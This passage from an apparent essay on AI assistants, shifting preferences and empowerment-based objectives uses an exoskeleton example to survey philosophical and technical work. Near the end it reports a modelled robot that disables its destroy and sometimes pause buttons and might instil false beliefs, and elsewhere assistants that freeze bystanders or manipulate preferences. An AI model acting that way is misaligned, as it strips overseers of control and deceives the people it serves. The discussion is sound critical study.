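So far the woman's present score of 6 has counted as her considered view of life with the exoskeleton. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that people often can't form such a view. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can't know what they are like before having them. Some are also personally transformative, meaning that they change what the person values. Becoming a parent can be both. Paul's examples also include a cochlear implant, which gives a deaf person a new sense. On her account, the 6 may be no estimate at all, rather than a low one, and a decision theory that multiplies values by probabilities would then lack a value to use. She suggested that such a choice may depend on whether the person wants to discover who she would become.

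An exoskeleton is probably a milder case than an implant. The woman would learn a good deal about the mountain by borrowing one for an afternoon, but not how a year of climbing would change her.

Villiger argues that an AI can't predict how much she would value a life she hasn't tried. Even if it has read all her messages, it needs a general rule to get from them to a prediction. It could use a rule about other people, such as "those who watch many climbing videos enjoy climbing", but the prediction would then depend on what those people value. Or it could use a rule about her own past, such as "she enjoys what she writes about warmly", but nothing in her past concerns this experience. An AI can't learn the answer from her earlier choices either, because she has never made such a choice knowing how much she would value the experience.

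This argument is strongest if she wants to understand why she would value the new life. If she only wants to know whether she would be happy in it, an accurate forecast may be enough, whatever it is based on. Villiger grants this for the sake of argument but replies that she would still be a stranger to the person she would become.

Some researchers hope that people could get to know that person by talking to an AI simulation of her. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), a randomised study, tested such AI-generated future selves with 192 people aged 18 to 28 who faced major decisions. The simulations influenced their decisions, but the researchers stress that these future selves are "simulations, not prophecies". A simulation that changes someone's mind without being accurate is one more way for an AI to influence her. Villiger doubts that even a good simulation would help more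 than a conversation with a real parent, or in this case a real climber, who used to be like her.

Even an AI that correctly predicted all four of the woman's scores would still not know how much weight to give her present and future preferences, which Villiger calls a normative question. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that a model can rank possible futures but can't settle what it will mean to become the person who lives one of them. Testimony from other users doesn't settle the weighting either. If 95 out of 100 say they would never go back, that is what we would expect from people who score the two lives 12 and 4. People who never tried an exoskeleton may be just as content.

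### Judges who know both lives

John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that if nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, that one is better. His test can be extended to ways of life. The woman has never lived with an exoskeleton, so by that test she isn't qualified to judge. Her later self has lived both with and without one and prefers having it, which suggests that the assistant should make the offer.

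However, Mill also thought that people can lose their capacity for finer pleasures by neglecting them, and he didn't trust the verdict of people who had. If climbing has left the woman unable to enjoy an ordinary walk, she remembers her old life but can no longer appreciate it. People who still enjoy both climbing and walking, perhaps because they wear an exoskeleton only at weekends, would be better judges. An assistant using Mill's test would have to find such people and rely on her being like them.

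Other philosophers and economists ask what a person would want if she knew more. The economist John Harsanyi held that her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was calm. On his view, the woman's score of 6 for the exoskeleton doesn't count if she gave it because she wrongly thinks the exoskeleton will hurt her knees, but it does count if she knows the facts and still prefers the park.

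Peter Railton's 1986 version appeals to what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and rational. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead. This works well when the missing information is medical, but it is harder to apply when the missing information is what a year of climbing feels like. Getting that information might change her preferences, and there is no obvious reason to use the ones she would have afterwards.

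Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an idealised self who had experienced every possible life might differ so much from the actual person that her advice would carry no authority. Railton's view partly avoids this problem, since his informed self advises the actual person rather than simply choosing for herself. But a good adviser has to care about the person she advises, and an informed self who had climbed every mountain might find it hard to take an attachment to one small park seriously.

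Carroll and colleagues treat such views as forms of privileged reward and doubt that designers could implement them, because nobody can reach the ideal state and report from it. An assistant can still apply a modest version of the idea by correcting her factual mistakes before asking what she wants.

### Preferences shaped by what was possible

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* calls such preferences adaptive. People form them unintentionally, because wanting what they can't have is unpleasant. Elster distinguished them from preferences people deliberately cultivate and from those they acquire by learning about the alternatives.

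His account could give us reason to doubt either the woman's earlier preference or her later one. For years she couldn't climb the mountain, so she may have talked herself out of wanting to. Her 6 would then be sour grapes, and the assistant would be wrong to treat it as a reason to withhold the exoskeleton. But her later score of 4 for life without it might also be adaptive. If her legs have weakened and she can't easily go back, she may tell herself that she never enjoyed the park much. To tell whether either preference is adaptive, we would have to know what options she had while it formed. An assistant could make her later preference more trustworthy by ensuring that she can still walk comfortably without the exoskeleton while that preference forms.

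Martha Nussbaum gives less weight to people's satisfaction with their circumstances. She wrote about malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water and felt no anger about it until a government programme showed them that their situation was neither normal nor acceptable. She argued that their earlier contentment was no reason to leave things as they were. She proposed judging policies by a list of central capabilities, including health, affiliation and play, which everyone should be able to exercise if they choose.

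By this standard, the assistant should probably make the exoskeleton available but leave the woman free not to use it. Her score of 6 might be a good reason for her to decline, but it doesn't justify withholding the choice from her. Nussbaum's list avoids the problem of scale because it doesn't depend on comparing scores between selves, though someone has to write the list.

The idea of adaptive preferences can also become a way to ignore people. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that philosophers shouldn't dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. A company that sells exoskeletons, for example, would find it convenient to believe that everyone who declines one has merely adapted to living without it.

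### Governing the path of change

Elster's concern with how a preference came about is close to Kanwal and Tran's approach in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). They argue that an AI system can't avoid taking part in how people construct their preferences, so designers should govern how preferences change over time instead of looking for a fixed set to satisfy.

The model includes the state of the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences. Those preferences have layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values. The model separates the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames options. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that meet five constraints.

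Inner coherence limits how far the assistant may set the layers against each other. If the woman prides herself on getting about under her own power, giving her an exoskeleton that she enjoys but feels ashamed of would go against this constraint. Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end of the period, she doesn't wish things had gone differently. This rules out nothing in the example, because she would endorse either life. Epistemic integrity requires that the assistant not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate on average. Empowerment under uncertainty means that when the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

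The remaining constraint, bounded influence, is the one that bears most directly on the exoskeleton. It compares her preferences at each time t with those she would have had under a baseline, such as an assistant that does very little. If Δ(t) is the distance between them, then

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t,

where B is a total budget and δ a limit at each step. We can measure her preference by how much higher she scores a year with the exoskeleton than a year without it. This goes from −4 to +8, a distance of 12. A limit of 10 would forbid the offer, and a limit of 15 would allow it, at least for the first year.

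Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she may ever be from the baseline, so spreading the change over several years wouldn't help. The budget also penalises changes that last. A shift of 2 that lasts six years uses as much of it as a shift of 12 that lasts one year. This is a sensible way to limit lasting manipulation, but it would also count against a teacher whose pupil kept a love of music for life.

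They criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. The criticism is fair, but they slightly overstate it by saying that inaction always satisfies the rule. Inaction always meets the requirement that no self be worse off, but Carroll and colleagues' rule rejects it whenever another plan benefits one self and harms none.

Constructive Alignment avoids this paralysis by letting designers decide how much change to allow. This leaves the main dispute open, because someone still has to choose the baseline, the limits and how to measure distance. Kanwal and Tran say their five constraints are normative choices and "not uniquely correct". They also say that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may itself be harmful. For a tutoring program, they suggest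 comparing the AI with a human tutor. A company that makes these choices itself could set a baseline and limits that permit whatever its product already does.

### Where the positions part

Most of these positions would lead to the same answer if the woman merely had a fact wrong, but they lead to different answers when both of her selves know the facts and still want different things.

These accounts differ on whether the history of a preference matters. Suppose that in one version of the story, the woman grew to love the mountain by climbing it, and in another, the assistant put her off the park with false reports of muggings. All four scores could be the same in both versions, in which case real-time reward, final reward and ParetoUD would treat them alike. Elster's account and Kanwal and Tran's would distinguish them, as would Harsanyi's, because her preference in the second version rests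 on a factual mistake. In experiments, slanted writing assistants have shifted people's stated opinions, so a rule that treats these cases alike is hard to defend.

Influence is harder to judge when it involves no false information. If the assistant told her nothing untrue but chose the sunniest days for her first climbs, we would need a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate, and we couldn't get one by checking whether her beliefs were accurate.

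The positions also differ on who has final authority. Under initial reward, her present self has it. Mill gives it to people who have experienced both lives, and Pettigrew lets her divide it between her selves. Nussbaum holds that some questions shouldn't be settled by any individual's preferences. More data about the woman couldn't resolve this dispute, because an assistant that knew everything about her would still have to choose a position or let her choose one.

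Before it acts, the assistant could at least tell her that people who take up climbing often lose interest in the park, and ask whether she would mind. Her answer may differ from what her scores suggest. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he valued seriousness a little less. He expects to become more like his friend Gail if he spends more time with her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a wish to have different preferences. If the woman has such a wish, she may want the exoskeleton even though she would now give the life it leads to a score of 6.

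Asking her also favours her present self, because only that self can answer. Someone who thinks her future self deserves an equal say could reasonably object. But that future self doesn't exist yet, and whether she ever will depends partly on how the assistant words the question.

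## Helping without inferring a goal: empowerment

An assistant could avoid choosing between the woman's present and future selves by expanding what she can do and leaving the goals to her, without trying to infer what she wants. It would offer the exoskeleton because she could reach more places with it, whether or not she would like the mountain. Such an assistant tries to increase her empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence future states.

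### Measuring influence in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. The empowerment of someone in state s is

𝓔(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), with I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

A is the sequence of actions she takes, S′ is the state she ends up in, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is how much learning her actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the state she ends up in. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution over her action sequences, so the measure describes what she could do rather than what she does.

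If each action has only one possible result, the woman's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach, so eight outcomes give 3 bits. She has 1 bit when she can reach only home and the park, and 1.58 bits when the exoskeleton lets her reach the mountain too. A second path to the park adds nothing. If the motor failed on half her climbs and left her in the park, she would have 1.17 bits.

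In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know her goal. They compared this assistant with one that inferred her goal from her moves. When blocks surrounded her in the centre of the grid, she always reached her goal with the empowerment assistant, in 4.8 steps on average. With the goal-inferring assistant, she always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average, if the assistant considered only two possible goals and one was correct. She reached it 55% of the time if neither was correct, and 50% if the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant put a block on her goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so they stayed stuck.

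Computing empowerment exactly takes too long while a person is playing a game. As a proxy in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, Du and colleagues simulated ten random sequences of actions from the craft's current state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a copilot that earned a bonus for this variance and 50 with one that didn't. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the first copilot and 17% with the second, because the first had learned to slow and steady the craft.

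Both copilots also earned a reward in training for landing in the right place, though they couldn't see where that was. The study therefore shows that empowerment is a useful addition to a goal, but not that it can replace one. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because hovering leaves more options open than landing. The proxy also assumes that randomness is the same everywhere. In a gusty spot, the simulated craft would scatter widely, so the proxy would be high even though the player would have little control.

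### Empowerment under actual behaviour

The original measure gives full credit for actions that a person would never take. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace it with effective empowerment, which they compute from how the person and the assistant actually behave:

𝓔(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

π_H and π_R are the ways the human and the robot choose their actions, aₜ is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead s⁺ tends to be. There is no maximum to find, so a program can estimate the quantity from recordings.

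It does this by contrastive learning. A neural network learns to match each situation and human action with a state that really followed, and to tell that state apart from states that followed other situations. Another network learns the same task without seeing the human's action. The difference between their scores approximates

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ],

up to a constant, which is how much more likely her action made that future. The assistant receives this difference as its reward and learns by trial and error.

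On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, this method learned more slowly than the variance proxy but did as well in the end. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, the proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and the new method did much better. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. Average scores in three kitchens were:

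| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Variance proxy | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred the reward did as badly as random moves, or worse, in two of the kitchens, so these results are weak evidence of what good goal inference could achieve. The partner was a program that imitated human players, not a real person. In one kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This made the partner's choice of pot matter more, but filling the nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner.

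Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and what people get out of it. If J is the average reward that the human earns, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for γ close enough to 1,

√𝓔 ≤ (β / e) · J.

The average reward is therefore at least (e / β) · √𝓔. For example, if β is 10 and effective empowerment is 1, the average reward is at least 0.27.

The proof assumes that the human follows the Boltzmann formula. It also assumes skill coverage, which means that every possible reward function is equally likely to be hers, so no state is more likely to matter to her than another. Finally, it assumes ergodicity, which means that she can eventually reach every state. The experiments used a γ of 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of only about ten steps, so the theorem doesn't directly explain their results. The theorem's guarantee is also about an average over all the reward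 functions that the human might have had. The woman has only one, and if she cares about nothing beyond the park, a guarantee about the average is of little use to her.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. When a programmer types something routine, anyone could guess the next few words, so her keystrokes have little influence on how the program turns out. The assistant should write the routine part and stop where she has a real decision to make.

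To train it, they take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and ask a language model how predictable the rest is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation for which

−log π̂(continuation | code so far) < η,

where π̂ is the language model's probability and η is a threshold. The information that her next word carries about the future can't exceed the entropy of that word, and the left-hand side is a rough estimate of the entropy. The assistant therefore takes over the words through which she would have had least influence.

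In the main simulations η was 0.32, so the assistant learned to continue the text only as far as it was at least 80% likely. Another language model played the programmer. The programmer solved 17.6% of 554 contest problems when the assistant was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative assistant. With different models in both roles, the lead was only 21.8% to 19.8%. The comparisons didn't include a programmer working alone.

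Ellis and colleagues also tested two assistants on 18 people, who spent 15 minutes with each. The first used their method, and the second was an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use the first. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the second's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The first assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The study measured what participants preferred and kept, so we can't tell whether they wrote better programs.

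In this version, η was 4, which lets the assistant continue until the text is only about 6% likely. By then, it is guessing a fair amount about what the programmer intends. It was even instructed to "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". The method needs no ratings and no explicit reward function, but a model that predicts what people will write next has learned a good deal about what they usually want.

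A predictable choice can also be important. Suppose the woman visits her sister every Sunday. An assistant that took over whatever it could predict might arrange the visit without asking, and she would lose the chance to decide to stay at home for once.

### Influence she doesn't want

The exoskeleton adds 0.58 bits to the woman's empowerment whether she loves or hates the mountain. A lamp that she can set to any of eight colours adds 3 bits, about five times as much, though nobody would call it the better gift. To avoid ranking the lamp higher, a designer has to leave its colour out of the description of the world, which means deciding that the colour doesn't matter.

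People also often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits where a couple can travel on holiday, but that an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child. An assistant that only maximised empowerment might try to stop them, for the same reason that Du and colleagues' copilot wouldn't land.

Effective empowerment seems to help, since it doesn't count options that a person never uses. But it depends on her current behaviour, which augmentation changes. Suppose we look only at where she goes this afternoon, and every trip succeeds. Her effective empowerment is then the entropy of her choices. If she loves the outdoors, she goes to the park 73% of the time without the exoskeleton, which gives 0.84 bits. With it, she climbs the mountain 84% of the time, which gives 0.76 bits. The exoskeleton has given her the outing she likes best, but her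 effective empowerment has fallen because she has become more predictable.

The measure would be highest, at 1.58 bits, if she chose among the three places at random. An assistant could therefore increase this short-term version of the measure by making her less sure of what she wants.

If the assistant instead pools the behaviour of equal numbers of outdoor lovers and homebodies, effective empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.49 bits when they all get exoskeletons. The pooled group makes varied use of the new option, though each person has a clear favourite. This is close to what skill coverage assumes. It suggests the measure works better for designing a tool for many people than for deciding whether to offer it to one of them.

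### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count the goals that a person can attain. They had proposed an earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). A goal is a set of states that she might want the world to be in, and her power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and C(g) is the probability that she would attain goal g if she had it, with a discount for delay. If she can be sure of attaining any one of k goals, she has log₂ k bits, as before. They suggest setting ζ to 2, so a goal she would attain half the time counts for only a quarter as much as a certain one. The robot never forms a belief about which goal she actually has.

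C(g) depends on how well she chooses, so more options can leave her with less power. Suppose she wants one item on a menu of k and picks by the Boltzmann formula, with her favourite worth 1 to her and the others 0. She gets it with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). When ζ is 2, her power is greatest at about e^β − 1 options. If β is 3, that is 19 options, which give her 2.4 bits of power. A hundred options would give her only 1.5 bits, compared with 6.6 by the 2005 measure.

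This answers part of the objection that more options can burden people, because an assistant using the formula wouldn't show the woman a hundred guided walks. But the only burden the formula measures is the risk of picking the wrong item. It leaves out the hour someone might spend worrying before choosing the right walk.

Counting goals doesn't solve the problem with the lamp either. If "the lamp is red" and "the lamp is blue" are separate goals, but all of the woman's reasons for going up the mountain fall under "be on the mountain", the lamp still gives her more power than being able to go up the mountain does. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of possible goals can distort the measure, because some goals have many more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to make every state a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

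### If the tool goes away

All these measures depend on what the assistant assumes about the future of the tool. Suppose that after a year of relying on the exoskeleton, the woman can no longer walk to the park without it. She has 1.58 bits while she has the frame and none if she loses it, whereas she had 1 bit before the assistant offered it. If the chance of losing it is d, her expected empowerment is

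1.58 × (1 − d).

This is more than 1 bit when d is below 37%. An assistant that assumes she will always have the frame sets d to zero, so it doesn't count her weaker legs as a loss.

Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot's model include some chance that the robot will stop working, or even work against people. This should make the robot less likely to make people depend on it. They also combine possible futures in a way that gives extra weight to bad ones. With the simplest settings, the robot averages 2^(−I) across the futures, and a lower average is better. By this rule, the exoskeleton is worth offering only if d is below 25%. But a designer still has to estimate d, and the maker of an exoskeleton has a reason to underestimate it.

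Dependence also gives the robot a reason to protect itself. In one of their models, a person has more power when the robot is running, and the robot controls whether its pause and destroy buttons work. For most settings of the model, it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would make her loss of power permanent. If she relies on it heavily or is likely to pause it often, it may disable the pause button as well. In a simulation where the robot raised her power from 90 bits to 100, it left only the pause button working if her chance of pressing it at each step was below about one in eleven and she was reasonably likely to press the destroy button.

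Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot resists only when this increases human power as they measure it. But a woman may want to get rid of her assistant for a reason the measure leaves out, such as wanting to manage by herself. Their robot might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them attain their goals. These are results and conjectures about small models, and nobody has yet tested the full measure with people.

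### Other people's options

Suppose there is only one exoskeleton to hire at the park gate, and the woman's assistant books it every Saturday. She gains the mountain and her neighbour loses it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied conflicts like this on grids of 25 squares, with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They said that the assistant disempowered the bystander if it left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant:

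| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when it maximises the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One that could only push boxes ended up on the bystander's goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the goal-inferring version did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because it assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's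 options.

These percentages show that an assistant with a goal-free objective can still harm others. They don't measure how often real assistants harm bystanders, because the program that generated the layouts deliberately started the user in cramped positions. They also count how often the bystander lost influence, not how much. In a further test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where serving the user alone had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

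A plain sum would also accept a large gain for one person in return for another's last option. Heitzig and Potham instead combine individual powers as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I),

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with least power. If ξ is 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined P of 0. If one has 3 bits and the other has none, P is −0.17, although their total is higher. If ξ is 2, no gain to three other people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking away one person's only bit. Heitzig and Potham chose this formula because they wanted strong protection for people with little power, which is a moral judgement that somebody who cared more about total power would reject.

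### What each approach gets wrong

An empowerment assistant avoids several of the mistakes that come from interpreting behaviour. For example, it would offer the woman the frame whatever her old walks seemed to show. Under the original measure of empowerment, it also has no reason to change her tastes to suit the help it gives, because the measure doesn't depend on them.

Goal inference avoids some mistakes that an assistant can make by increasing empowerment. An assistant that knows a person wants to land a spacecraft won't keep it in the air, and one that knows she doesn't care about lamps won't buy her one. Goal inference can also be faster, as it was on Du and colleagues' grid when the true goal was one of only two candidates. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. An assistant that had mistakenly put a block on the goal could switch to increasing empowerment,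 which would lead it to move the block.

Using empowerment still requires a view about what matters to people. Somebody has to decide which states count as different, how far ahead to look, and whose influence to include. Yang and colleagues looked three steps ahead, far enough to detect a blocked corridor but not the slow weakening of someone's legs. Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities also ranks abilities without asking each person what she wants, but anyone can read the list and object to it. In an empowerment measure, the equivalent judgements are in the description of the world, where a user is unlikely to find them.

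Leaving the woman's wants out of the measure is still useful when evidence about them is poor. A designer could get some of this benefit by using empowerment as a limit. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could serve a person's inferred goals as long as it doesn't reduce people's combined long-run power. But the robot might then have to refuse if the woman asked it to help her give her exoskeleton away.

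They also suggest weighting each possible goal by how likely she is to have it, and updating the weights as the robot learns. The lamp's weight would soon become small. But the assistant would need evidence to set the mountain's weight, and the walks she took before she had the exoskeleton are poor evidence. If the assistant misread them, the weight could fall so low that offering her the frame no longer seemed worthwhile, and she would never get the chance to correct the mistake. A minimum weight on every goal would prevent this, but the assistant would sometimes offer her things she doesn't want.
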